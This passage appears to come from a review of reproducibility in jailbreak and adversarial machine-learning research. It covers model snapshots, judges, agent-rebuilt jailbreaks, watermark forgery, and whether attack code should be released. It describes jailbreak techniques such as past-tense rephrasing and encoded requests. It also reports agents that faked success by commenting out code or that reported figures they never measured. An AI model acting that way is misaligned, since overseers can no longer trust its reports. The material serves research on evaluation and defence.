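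When the judge is a hosted model, its snapshot matters too. Evertz and colleagues tested a published method of detecting hateful tweets with several versions of GPT-4, because the original paper specified only "GPT-4". The method found 82% of the hateful tweets with the June 2023 snapshot, but 41% with a preview version from January 2024, which applied a stricter standard for what counts as hate. If a team switched between these snapshots halfway through a project, a defence with no effect could appear to halve the number of hateful replies.

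A judge can be correct in labelling an answer "not harmful" even when the model didn't resist the attack, because the model may not have understood the request. Many jailbreaks disguise the request as code, reversed text or pictures made of characters, which smaller models sometimes can't decipher. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to only 24.8% on average when they used jailbreaks. The success rate on plain requests therefore belongs in the paper next to the rate under attack.

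The requests used to test a model also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one asked for something that clearly broke the rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list is therefore little evidence about a model's safety.

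### What to record

Evertz and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both set out what researchers should report. Combined with the other findings above, their advice gives a record like this:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full dated identifier of a hosted model; the repository and exact revision of an open one | Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 4.63% and 16.11% |
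| Access | The dates of the experiment, and whether it used a programming interface or a website | The provider may change the filters around a fixed snapshot |
| Quantization | The number of bits, the source of the files, and the software that ran them with its version | CodeLlama at 8 bits gave 14.29% or 63.27% |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none | It can tell the model what to refuse or keep secret |
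| Chat template | The exact format, including its markers | A model may behave differently if the markers aren't the ones it was trained on |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, maximum length and random seed | Temperature can change the result of repeated attempts even when the rate for single replies stays level |
| Attempts | The number per request, how the best was chosen, and any assistant model | A 5% chance becomes 40% over ten independent attempts |
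| Judge | The model and snapshot, its full prompt, what it read, and its error rates on replies labelled by people | The same replies scored 3% or 83% |
| Raw outputs | Every prompt, reply and verdict, including failures | Others can apply a different judge later |

Papers that use open models need to state the exact revision, because developers update these models too. Microsoft released an improved Phi-3 Mini under the same name, but it published scores for both versions and documented the change, so researchers can tell which one they have.

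A second team can use this record and the attack code to rerun an experiment on an open model. According to Hong and colleagues, fixed seeds and decoding settings allow an exact replay if the hardware and software also stay the same. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some common software for running these models introduces its own randomness, so small differences may remain.

Even a complete record can't guarantee that a second team will be able to repeat an experiment on a hosted model, because the team needs the provider's cooperation. The provider may have withdrawn the snapshot or changed the filters. If a jailbreak that once worked 60% of the time now works 5% of the time, the original measurement may have been wrong, the second team may have set something up differently, or the provider may have fixed the weakness. Hong and colleagues therefore treat such results as "timestamp-anchored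 measurements", which describe a system on a particular date.

Once a model is no longer available, the raw outputs are the most valuable part of the record. Nobody can generate new replies, but anyone can still check how the old ones were scored. Hong and colleagues compared judges using existing outputs, without querying the target model again.

### Open models or the systems people use

Schwinn and colleagues argue that academic researchers should prioritise open models. Anyone can test a defence on an open model with full access, whereas a proprietary system may seem robust only because its details are secret. They also argue that open models are now capable enough to be representative, and that making even a small one robust is still an unsolved problem. They want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no public implementation.

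Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for adversarial research, finding weaknesses in real systems and understanding robustness scientifically, and want researchers to state in each paper which one they are pursuing. An attack on a deployed system can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. They think scientific work should concentrate on narrow problems that researchers can define and measure. One example is the secret-key test, where researchers can check whether an attack succeeded by searching the reply for the key.

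The objection to both papers, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that criminals attack the systems people actually use. Deployed models come with input filters, output filters and user monitoring, and researchers who study a model on its own may miss weaknesses in how those parts work together. Human testers, for instance, found that they could get around most leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks on simplified problems had not revealed.

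Hong and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. They ran the same 16 attacks on five models whose files they could inspect and on six that they could reach only through a provider. GPTFUZZER, which repeatedly rewrites its prompts, was the strongest attack on all five inspectable models but on only one of the six hosted ones. The study used only 100 requests and an automatic judge, so the rankings could change, but these results are a good reason to test a hosted system directly before making claims about it. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended findings from some models to others without enough evidence.

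The case for open models is much stronger when the aim is to compare methods than when it is to show a weakness in a deployed system. Two teams can compare their jailbreaks only if both can test the same model, possibly a year apart. One successful attack is enough to show a weakness in a deployed system, and the provider can confirm it while the system is still running. A team that wants to do both can compare methods on an open model and add a dated test of the deployed system.

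Schwinn and colleagues also suggest that providers give researchers special access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period. Other teams could then repeat experiments on proprietary models, at least until the period ended. The public version could still change, so researchers would have to specify which of the two they had tested.

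## Rebuilding attacks from papers, and withholding attack code

To repeat a jailbreak experiment, a second team needs access to the model and a working copy of the attack. If the original researchers released no usable code, the team has to rebuild the attack from the paper. This used to be slow, but software agents (language models that plan a task, write code and run it) can now do much of the work in under an hour. That helps researchers check results, but it also helps people misuse attacks whose inventors withheld the code.

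### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by agents

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into running programs. A planning agent reads the paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification of the steps, settings and prompts. A coding agent implements the specification and checks that the program runs. An auditing agent compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends back a list of deviations. The coding and auditing agents repeat this until the auditor finds no deviations or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

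Fang and colleagues used the system on 30 attacks. For 22, the agents could consult official code, and for the other eight they had only the text of the paper. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96. The researchers then measured each attack's success rate under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper, matching the target model and, where they could, the judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported.

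### Why the average gap is misleading

That average is close to zero because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. One rebuilt attack beat its published rate by 20 points and another fell 16 points short, so the average gap for those two is only +2 points. Fang and colleagues also report the average size of the gap regardless of direction, which is 5.7 points. Twelve of the 30 attacks missed the published rate by more than five points.

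Splitting the attacks by whether the agents had official code gives these averages:

| Agents worked from | Attacks | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Average gap | Average gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | 81.8% | 83.8% | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Paper alone | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| All | 30 | 84.0% | 84.3% | +0.3 | 5.9 |

The last figure is 5.9 rather than 5.7 because three of the gaps that Fang and colleagues print don't match the two rates beside them.

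Some of the spread is probably chance. More than half of the rebuilt rates are even whole percentages, as they would be if the researchers had tested 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, two measurements on separate sets of 50 requests can differ by about 16 points through sampling alone, though the margin is smaller if both use the same requests. But Fang and colleagues attribute the largest overshoot partly to more reliable retries in the rebuilt version. In that case the agents improved the attack, so its 88% success rate does not reproduce the published 68%.

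The procedure also raises the average. Whenever a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, a different agent looked for the cause, revised the code and retested it, and the system kept the revision only if it did at least as well. Six attacks went through this second pass, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the second pass the overall average would have been roughly −1.5.

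Even retesting unchanged code would have tended to raise the average, because the rule selects attacks that may have had an unlucky first test and discards the second result if it is worse. Four attacks overshot by more than 10 points, but the system had no second pass for those.

The rule makes sense for building a collection of attacks to test models with, because a low success rate often means faulty code, and a faulty attack makes a model look safer than it is. But the average is a biased measure of how faithfully agents reproduce papers. The results from before the second pass would be a fairer measure.

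### What official code adds

Fang and colleagues also had the agents rebuild five attacks twice, once with the official code and once from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. The average reported in the papers was 77.0%. Nearly half of the difference between the two rebuilds came from one complicated attack, which succeeded every time with the code and only about half the time without it. Papers tend to leave out details such as default settings and the exact format of messages, and complicated attacks have more of these details.

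For the other four attacks, the version built from the paper alone came closer to the published success rate because the version built with the code overshot it. Fang and colleagues had chosen some of the five attacks for their large overshoots, so this pattern may not hold in general. It does show that a higher success rate does not necessarily mean a more faithful reproduction.

The result can also depend heavily on which models run the agents. When Fang and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 as the planner instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate of the same complicated attack dropped from 100% to 46%. With no planner it was 94%, so using Kimi K2.5 was worse than having no planner. An attack rebuilt by agents may therefore do badly because of the agents rather than because of a problem in the paper.

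Two programs can have the same success rate but use different methods, so Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code by hand. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. The eight attacks rebuilt from text had no official code to compare with, so the evidence for them is mainly the success rate and the auditing agent's approval.

### A reproduction by hand

*Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes a university course project that repeated a published attack on the Tree-Ring watermark, using the original team's released code. Tree-Ring marks images from generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step. It hides a pattern in the starting noise, and a detector later estimates that noise from the finished image and looks for the pattern. The attack forges the mark, so that the detector accepts an image that the marked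 generator never made.

| | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | Eight A40s with 48 GB each | Two free T4s with 14.6 GB each |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit throughout | 16-bit for the marked generator, 32-bit for the attacker's |
| Time per forgery | About 30 seconds to two minutes | About five and a half minutes |
| Genuine marked pictures accepted | 100% | 6 of 6 |
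| Unmarked pictures accepted | 1% | 0 of 6 |
| Forged pictures accepted | 97% | 5 of 6 |

The released code had no 16-bit mode. When Tamim and colleagues added one, the detector's calculation overflowed and returned no valid number, so they patched the code to do the sensitive step in 32 bits. The patched program gave exactly the same detection result in both modes on one test picture. They point out that they built this test only after the patch, so it confirms that the patched version works but doesn't prove what caused the original fault. They also had to use a copy of the attacker's generator from another source because its developer had withdrawn the original.

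Tamim and colleagues reported that five of six forgeries succeeded, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. They did not rerun the attack to get closer to the published 97%, and they wrote that they were not claiming the attack was weaker than reported. They were right not to claim this, because even if the true success rate is 97%, at least one of six forgeries will fail about one time in six.

They also published a prediction that failed. After reading the detector's code, they expected it to round its strongest results to exactly zero, and they modified it partly for that reason. The rounding did not occur in any of 18 measurements. All 18 used the same watermark key, which they call the study's most serious limitation because results could vary between keys.

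The released attack runs with one command, but the students' notebook has 375 lines, and nearly half of them only make the old code work on different hardware with newer software. A line count is a poor measure of hours worked. However, artifact committees usually test code in the environment its authors specify, and this project shows that running it elsewhere can take much more work.

### Agents that check and preserve artifacts

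Conferences could use agents for some of that work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rates how reproducible a paper looks and then has an agent try to install and run its code. They tested the tool on machine-learning papers of all kinds from the 744-paper survey and checked its results against the survey team's record of which artifacts ran.

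The complete tool classified 72% of 126 papers correctly. A program that always answered "does not run" would have scored slightly higher, because 74% of the artifacts in this set did not run. The agent got only nine of the 33 working artifacts to run. It also reported success on 11 that the survey team had not got to run. Some of those may be real successes counted as errors, but others may be false, since in one trial during development the agent made a program "run" by commenting out all of its code.

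Heye and colleagues recommend the rating step as a first filter, but it rejected only six of 130 papers, so it saves almost no effort. Three of those six had working code. Their agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current model might do much better, but their results don't yet support using the tool to reject artifacts.

Agents have done better at preserving lessons from one reproduction for the next. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through the official code of 36 papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent produced repaired code, installation scripts, programs to start each experiment, and a guide explaining its choices. Agents that had not seen this work then tried to reproduce 1,029 published measurements, using either the official code or the improved package. The papers cover machine learning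 in general rather than adversarial research.

The average success rate across four models was 76.4% with the official code and 92.6% with the package. The weakest model gained 23.2 percentage points and the strongest 5.5. These rates are higher than a random set of papers would give, because Wang and colleagues kept only the 70% of their initial measurements that five people had already reproduced.

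Their rule for a match depends on how much each result varies from run to run. Five people ran each experiment, and a new result had to fall within

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the five results and $s$ their standard deviation. If five runs of the twenty-step PGD attack on the 2017 network gave robust accuracies of 45.6%, 45.7%, 45.8%, 45.9% and 46.0%, the permitted range would be 45.3% to 46.3%. Someone who ran seven steps by mistake and got 50.0% would fail this test, although one reading of the 744-paper survey's 5% tolerance would have let that result through. For results that vary a lot, the rule is more lenient. In 328 of the 1,029 measurements, the five results differed by more than 10% of the published figure, and the permitted range then extends by more than 5% of that figure in each direction.

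Agents sometimes reported figures they had not properly measured, so a matching number was not enough. A separate auditing agent rejected 173 of the 869 matching results that one model obtained from official code. Another agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Two people who checked 818 outcomes found 39 invalid ones, eight of which the auditor had missed.

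The packages cost $139.61 per paper in model fees. They lowered the fees for later attempts by about a fifth, and Wang and colleagues calculate that three of the four models would recover the cost after 8 to 13 repetitions of the whole set. That calculation leaves out the fourth and cheapest model, which saved about $66 per repetition and would need around 76 repetitions. Few papers will be reproduced that many times, so the higher success rate is a better argument for the packages. Wang and colleagues warn that a package can also preserve a mistaken choice. If it contained a badly configured attack, the defence would look stronger than it is to every later user.

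### The dispute over releasing attack code

Supporters of open attack code argue that without a working copy, others can't verify an attack's success rate or test a defence against it. The rebuilt jailbreaks illustrate the second point. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 against ten models with the same judge. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, half the attacks never succeeded and the average success rate was 9%, yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A developer with only a few attacks to test could easily have missed that weakness.

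Opponents answer that releasing code makes misuse easier, because anyone can run a finished program with one command, whereas putting a published idea into practice takes skill and time. The Tree-Ring project supports both sides. Its released code let three people check a published result on free equipment, and a forger could use it to produce the same result on that equipment in under six minutes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system may make known attacks easier to use. They call for responsible release practices and have published the system's code.

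Between full release and secrecy, researchers have several compromises:

- **Staged release** means publishing part of the material first and the rest later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. With an attack, the delay gives a provider time to protect a hosted model, but copies of an open model that people have already downloaded stay vulnerable. Until the rest comes out, outsiders also can't check the result, and by then the provider may have changed the model.
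- **Access on request** lets researchers decide who gets the code. It works only while they answer their mail, and it lets them refuse a likely critic. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of ten detectors in 2017 even after asking. An independent committee that held the code would avoid the conflict of interest.
- **Withheld prompts** keep the exact wording of an attack out of the paper. This makes misuse harder, but readers then can't check whether the judge scored the replies correctly. Researchers can reduce the loss by publishing a complete demonstration on a harmless task, such as getting a model to reveal a made-up secret key.

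All three are easier to defend when researchers say what they withheld and why. Few of the papers with unreleased data in the 744-paper survey included this information.

The dispute over Glaze concerns the code of a protective tool developed at the University of Chicago. Glaze makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong style. Its developers give the program away but keep the source code private because they believe publishing it would help people defeat the protection. In 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that simple image processing, such as enlarging the pictures with ready-made software, could largely undo the protection of Glaze and two similar tools. Such methods don't require knowing how the tool works internally.

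Secrecy is especially risky for this kind of defence because a better version of the tool can't protect pictures that people have already copied. If outsiders can examine the code early, they may find a weakness before thousands of artists rely on the tool. A tool that only stops casual copying may still be worth using, since most people who imitate a style aren't security researchers. But artists need to know whether that is all the protection they are getting, and independent tests are the best way to find out.

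### Code that endangers the people who run it

Released code can also harm the researchers who download it. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) used automatic tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from all kinds of security research, published at the four leading security conferences from 2023 to 2025. The tools produced 132,431 warnings. For each of the 50 most widespread types of warning, Rani and Rossow examined five examples in context.

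Of these 250 warnings, 138 were false alarms and 102 pointed to unsafe habits that no outsider could exploit in the way the artifact used the code. Only ten (4%) were plausible risks if someone reused the code in a realistic setting. The sample leaves out the rarer types of warning and weights the rest equally, so the 4% can't be applied to all 132,431 warnings.

One of the ten was a program that saved results to a file and reloaded them later. The file was in a Python format that can run hidden commands when loaded, and the program checked the file only after loading it. Anyone who shared a test file along with a results file containing such commands could have run them on another researcher's computer. This risk is particularly relevant to adversarial researchers, because a common way of loading trained networks uses the same format, and a good evaluation of a defence often starts with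 downloading a trained network.

Withholding code would prevent this harm, but with needless drawbacks, since authors can fix most such faults and users can run unfamiliar code on an isolated machine. Rani and Rossow want artifact committees, which check whether code works, to consider its security too. An agent they built for this purpose correctly separated real concerns from false alarms in 94% of the 250 cases.

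### What withholding still protects

If agents can rebuild an attack from the text of a paper, keeping the code private protects much less than it once did. The best evidence is the eight text-only jailbreaks, whose rebuilt versions succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time, on average only 4.5 percentage points below the rates the papers reported. For these attacks, a person with access to good coding agents could have replaced the missing code in perhaps half an hour, for some model fees.

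The eight cases come from only seven papers, and all are text-based attacks that work without access to the model's gradients. Fang and colleagues chose papers that had used two common sets of test requests, so the cases are not a random sample. Two also went through the second pass that favours higher rates. In three cases, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge where the original researchers had used people, and this change may explain part of the agreement or disagreement with the published rates.

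The cases also don't show what happens when researchers deliberately withhold essential details. Fang and colleagues classed an attack as text-only when they had no usable official code for it, whatever the reason. The planning agent copies prompts word for word from the paper because small changes in wording can alter the result. An attack should therefore be harder to rebuild from a paper that leaves out the prompts than from one that leaves out only the code, but none of the eight cases tests this.

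Withholding code probably still gives some protection when an attack is complicated. The attack that succeeded every time with official code and half the time without it is only one example, and succeeding half the time may be enough for someone who can keep trying. Better agents will probably narrow the difference. The agents in this study ran on companies' commercial models, so those companies could make rebuilding attacks harder by refusing such requests, at least until open models can do the work equally well.

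As agents get better at rebuilding attacks from papers, withholding code hinders verification more than misuse, at least for attacks whose papers already include the full method and prompts. Someone misusing an attack needs only a version that works, but a researcher checking a published success rate needs the same attack. If a version rebuilt from the paper gives a rate 10 points off the published one, the researcher can't tell whether the paper or the rebuilding caused the gap.

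## What it costs to change the research question after running experiments

With working code and a full list of settings, a second team can repeat an experiment, but it can't tell whether the researchers chose their question before or after they saw the results. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have good reasons to change a question midway, since a failed attack or a broken defence often suggests a better one. However, their old data may not fit the new question, and the result they pick out may be partly due to luck. If they change a defence, they also have to attack it again.

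### From psychology to machine learning

The term HARKing comes from Kerr's *HARKing* (1998), a psychology paper, and means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. Suppose a team tests whether a filter stops jailbreaks and finds no overall effect, but notices that it stopped most of the jailbreaks written in French. If the paper begins by predicting that the filter would stop French jailbreaks, readers will mistake a pattern found in the data for a successful prediction. The team can't test that hypothesis on the same data, because it chose the hypothesis to fit them.

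*Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)*, from the online research-practice guide The Embassy of Good Science, summarises twelve possible harms that Kerr listed. They include building theories on false positives and failing to tell other researchers what did not work. The guide also reports surveys in which up to 58% of researchers had engaged in HARKing. Most of this evidence comes from psychology, so it is a poor guide to how common the practice is in machine learning.

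Kerr suspected that the costs exceed the benefits but conceded that the question was open. Rubin later argued in *The Costs of HARKing* that Kerr's twelve costs are misconceived, lack evidence, have other causes or don't account for the protection that peer review and public data provide. Even so, Rubin thinks it is never acceptable to construct a hypothesis from the results and pass it off as an earlier one. Public data offers some protection in adversarial research, because a critic who has the raw outputs can run an analysis that the team left out, but it doesn't help with runs that the team deleted.

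Honest researchers can run into a similar problem. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish two ways of getting a misleading result. One is fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. The other, which they think is more common, involves a single test that the researcher would have chosen differently if the data had been different. They write it as

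$$T(y;\phi(y))$$

where $y$ is the data, $T$ the test and $\phi$ the researcher's choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. Because $\phi$ depends on $y$, the usual error rates for a single test no longer apply.

Suppose a team tries a filter on five kinds of jailbreak, looks at a chart of the results and runs a significance test only on the most promising kind. The team can truthfully say that it ran one test. But if the filter does nothing and each kind has an independent 5% chance of producing a "significant" result, the chance that at least one does is 23%. Unless the team recorded its plan in advance, readers can't tell how many other comparisons it might have made.

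Gelman and Loken are mainly concerned with small effects, small samples and noisy measurements. They say that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurements were precise. For example, when Tramèr and colleagues reduced one defence's accuracy from 50% to 0.16%, the drop was so large that the number of analyses they had considered hardly mattered. That number matters much more when a defence lowers the attack success rate by three percentage points on 100 requests.

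In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described habits related to HARKing, though they did not use that word. They complained that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples comes from Steinhardt's own adversarial research. He had written that data with many irrelevant features "give the attacker more room to construct attacks", without running any experiment on the effect of the number of features.

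Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised papers that propose several changes at once and don't test them separately. Such a paper may credit a new network design with a gain that came from better tuning. They cite a re-test of language models that found this mistake. In the re-test, a well-tuned design from 1997, hardly modified since, performed best. The original researchers had asked whether their new designs were better, but their experiments could not separate the effect of the design from the effect of the tuning.

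Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, compare HARKing with the machine-learning mistake of continuing to adjust a model or its success measure after seeing the test score. In their example of how much a question's wording can matter, a model predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Few posts reach ten shares, so always predicting "no" would also score high on the first question. A researcher who tried both questions might publish the first result as a success and discard the second as a failure.

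### When the old runs don't fit the new question

Suppose a team runs 200 jailbreak prompts on model A and keeps only the 80 that succeed. The team then asks whether model B is safer and runs those 80 prompts on B. Suppose also that the two models are equally safe, with each prompt having a 40% chance of succeeding on each model, independent of its result on the other. The success rate of the kept prompts on A is 100%, because the team selected them that way. On B it is about 40%, or 32 prompts out of 80, so B looks far safer even though the models are equally safe.

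A larger experiment wouldn't help. With 20,000 prompts, the team would keep about 8,000, and the gap would still be about 60 points. A significance test would make the false conclusion look even more certain, because it accounts for chance but not for how the team chose the prompts.

It may seem enough to run the 80 prompts on model A again, so that both models get a fresh test. Whether that works depends on why the prompts succeeded the first time. In all three cases below, each model's average success rate over the 200 prompts is 40%:

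| Why a prompt succeeds | A, run again on the kept 80 | B on the kept 80 | Either model on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the two sets of successes are unrelated | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Every prompt has a 40% chance on every attempt | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Half the prompts have a 70% chance on A and 10% on B, and the other half the reverse | 62.5% | 17.5% | 40% |

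Running A again removes the false difference only in the second case. In the last case, about 70 of the 80 kept prompts come from the half that suits A, so the set stays biased against A however often the team repeats the test. To remove the difference reliably, the team has to run B on all 200 original prompts. This takes 120 more runs if the team saved the other 120 prompts. If it deleted them, it needs a new set of prompts and has to run both models again.

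The 80 prompts are still useful for a different question, how often a jailbreak that works on A also works on B. The success rate on B answers it, and a researcher studying how attacks transfer between models might have designed the experiment this way from the start. DEEPSEC's replayed attacks also tested transfer, though readers thought they showed more than that.

A new question may also need a baseline that the team never ran. A team that first asked whether a jailbreak could break a model at all had no need to try the same requests without it. To claim that the jailbreak works better than repeating the plain requests, the team needs those runs, with the same number of attempts. If the provider has since withdrawn the model snapshot, the team would have to run both the baseline and the jailbreak on another one.

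A new research question may require details that the team didn't record because they seemed unimportant when the runs began. For example, a team that never planned to study temperature may not have logged it, and if the software's default changed during the project, nobody can tell which replies came from which setting. This is a good reason to log every setting from the first day, even those the team doesn't expect to analyse.

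Even complete records may not be enough to answer a new question if the team changed the configuration between experiments. Suppose it tested one attack on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on the January 2024 snapshot, and then decided to compare the attacks. Evertz and colleagues found that the newer snapshot leaked a secret key about three and a half times as often under the same set of attacks. The second attack could therefore look much better just because the team ran it on the newer snapshot. No statistical correction can separate the effect of the attack from that of the snapshot if each attack ran on a different one. The team has to rerun at least one attack so that it has results for both on the same snapshot.

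### How choosing the best result inflates it

Researchers who revise a project usually try several variants and continue with the one that scores best. The winner's score is then too high on average, because the best score is likely to belong to a variant that was lucky on those test inputs. If $k$ equally good variants have a true accuracy of $p$ and the team tests each on $n$ inputs, the best score exceeds $p$ by roughly

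$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of a single score. The factor $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and it is about 1.87 for 20 draws. With a true accuracy of 50% and 100 test inputs, the standard error is 5 points, so the best of 20 variants will score about 59%. The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points for other cases:

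| Variants tried | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The number of test inputs affects the inflation more than the number of variants does. Going from 20 variants to 100 increases it by about a third, while going from 1,000 inputs to 100 roughly triples it. Jailbreak studies are especially prone to it because many use only 50 or 100 requests. This kind of selection has little effect on image studies that test on 10,000 pictures.

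The calculation assumes that the variants make unrelated mistakes, but variants of one defence tend to fail on the same inputs. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A rough calculation that treats all the classifiers as equally accurate gives a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, the best of 20 models would gain about 6 points from luck on 100 pictures, instead of the 9 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

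The simplest remedy is for the team to choose the winning variant on one set of inputs and measure it on another set it hasn't used. In the example, the winning variant would score about 59% on the first 100 inputs and about 50% on the next 100. If the team adjusts the variant after seeing the second score, it needs more unused inputs to get an unbiased estimate.

### How repeated use of a test set can mislead

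Selection can do more damage when each result guides the next choice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They used 10,000 examples for training and set aside another 10,000 for testing, called a holdout set.

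An imaginary analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was at least one standard error in size in each. The analyst then built a classifier in which the 500 of these attributes with the strongest training correlations voted on the label. Its reported accuracy on the same holdout set was over 63%, but it did no better than guessing on fresh examples.

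The excess comes from many small chance correlations adding up. With 10,000 examples, chance alone typically moves the correlation between an attribute and the label by about 0.01. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass the analyst's check by luck, and their correlations on the holdout set will average about 0.015 in the chosen direction. Over 500 votes, this shifts the total by 7.6 towards the correct label, while the random part of the total has a standard deviation of about 22. A shift of a third of a standard deviation is enough to get 63% of the holdout examples right. If the analyst had instead chosen the best of 10,000 unrelated classifiers fixed in advance, luck would have added only about two percentage points.

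For $k$ models fixed in advance and a test set of $n$ examples, Mania and colleagues put the likely error of the test scores on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. When researchers choose each model based on earlier scores, the error can be as large as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the second guarantee as exponentially worse in the number of models. Ignoring constant factors, a test set that gives reliable scores for a million models fixed in advance is guaranteed to do so for only about 14 chosen adaptively.

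Dwork and colleagues also proposed a safeguard called the reusable holdout. The researcher never sees the holdout data and submits each question to a program, which compares the answers on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, the program returns the training answer, and the researcher learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%, and when 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier. The program used lower settings than the mathematical proof requires, so the experiment is evidence that the method can work in practice with less protection.

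### Why the damage is often smaller than feared

The worst case requires someone to combine lucky results almost as systematically as that analyst did. To see what happens in ordinary research, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been using the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 models and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet models.

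That looks like the result of years of tuning to the old pictures, but the pattern doesn't fit. Later models had benefited from more rounds of tuning, so their accuracy should have dropped further. Instead, they lost less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the relation was approximately

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

A model with 90% accuracy on the old set would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. A gain of five points on the old pictures therefore meant a gain of more than eight on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that overuse of the old test sets was unlikely to have caused the drop.

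Contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, provide similar evidence. Entrants can check their scores repeatedly on one test set, but a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two sets in over 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined tuning that improves the score on the validation data but selects a model that does worse on new data. This happened to some degree in about 40% of tuning runs. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many ways of splitting the data, reduced the problem considerably compared with a single holdout set.

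Several conditions probably protected these benchmarks, including their large test sets. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could use ImageNet's 50,000 pictures to measure over 257,000 typical models, if they fixed the models in advance, with a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the truth. The similarity between models raised this number about fourfold. The number of classes may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit, and ImageNet has 1,000.

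A jailbreak benchmark with 100 requests lacks the first of these protections. Even before any selection, a single measurement near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. The reassuring studies also measure ordinary accuracy on a fixed kind of data. Someone testing a defence needs to know how well it would work against an attacker who changes tactics, which depends on more than the choice of test pictures.

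### Why a revised defence needs a new attack

Suppose a team designs an attack against its own defence, and robust accuracy falls to 10%. The team adds a step that blocks this attack, reruns it and measures 60%. The second figure is no evidence that the defence now resists attackers, because the team chose the new step for its effect on the old attack. To test the revised defence, somebody has to design another attack that takes the new step into account.

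The problem differs from an overused test set. The accuracy measured for a defence $D$ under an attack $a$ has two parts:

$$A(D,a) = A^{*}(D) + g(D,a)$$

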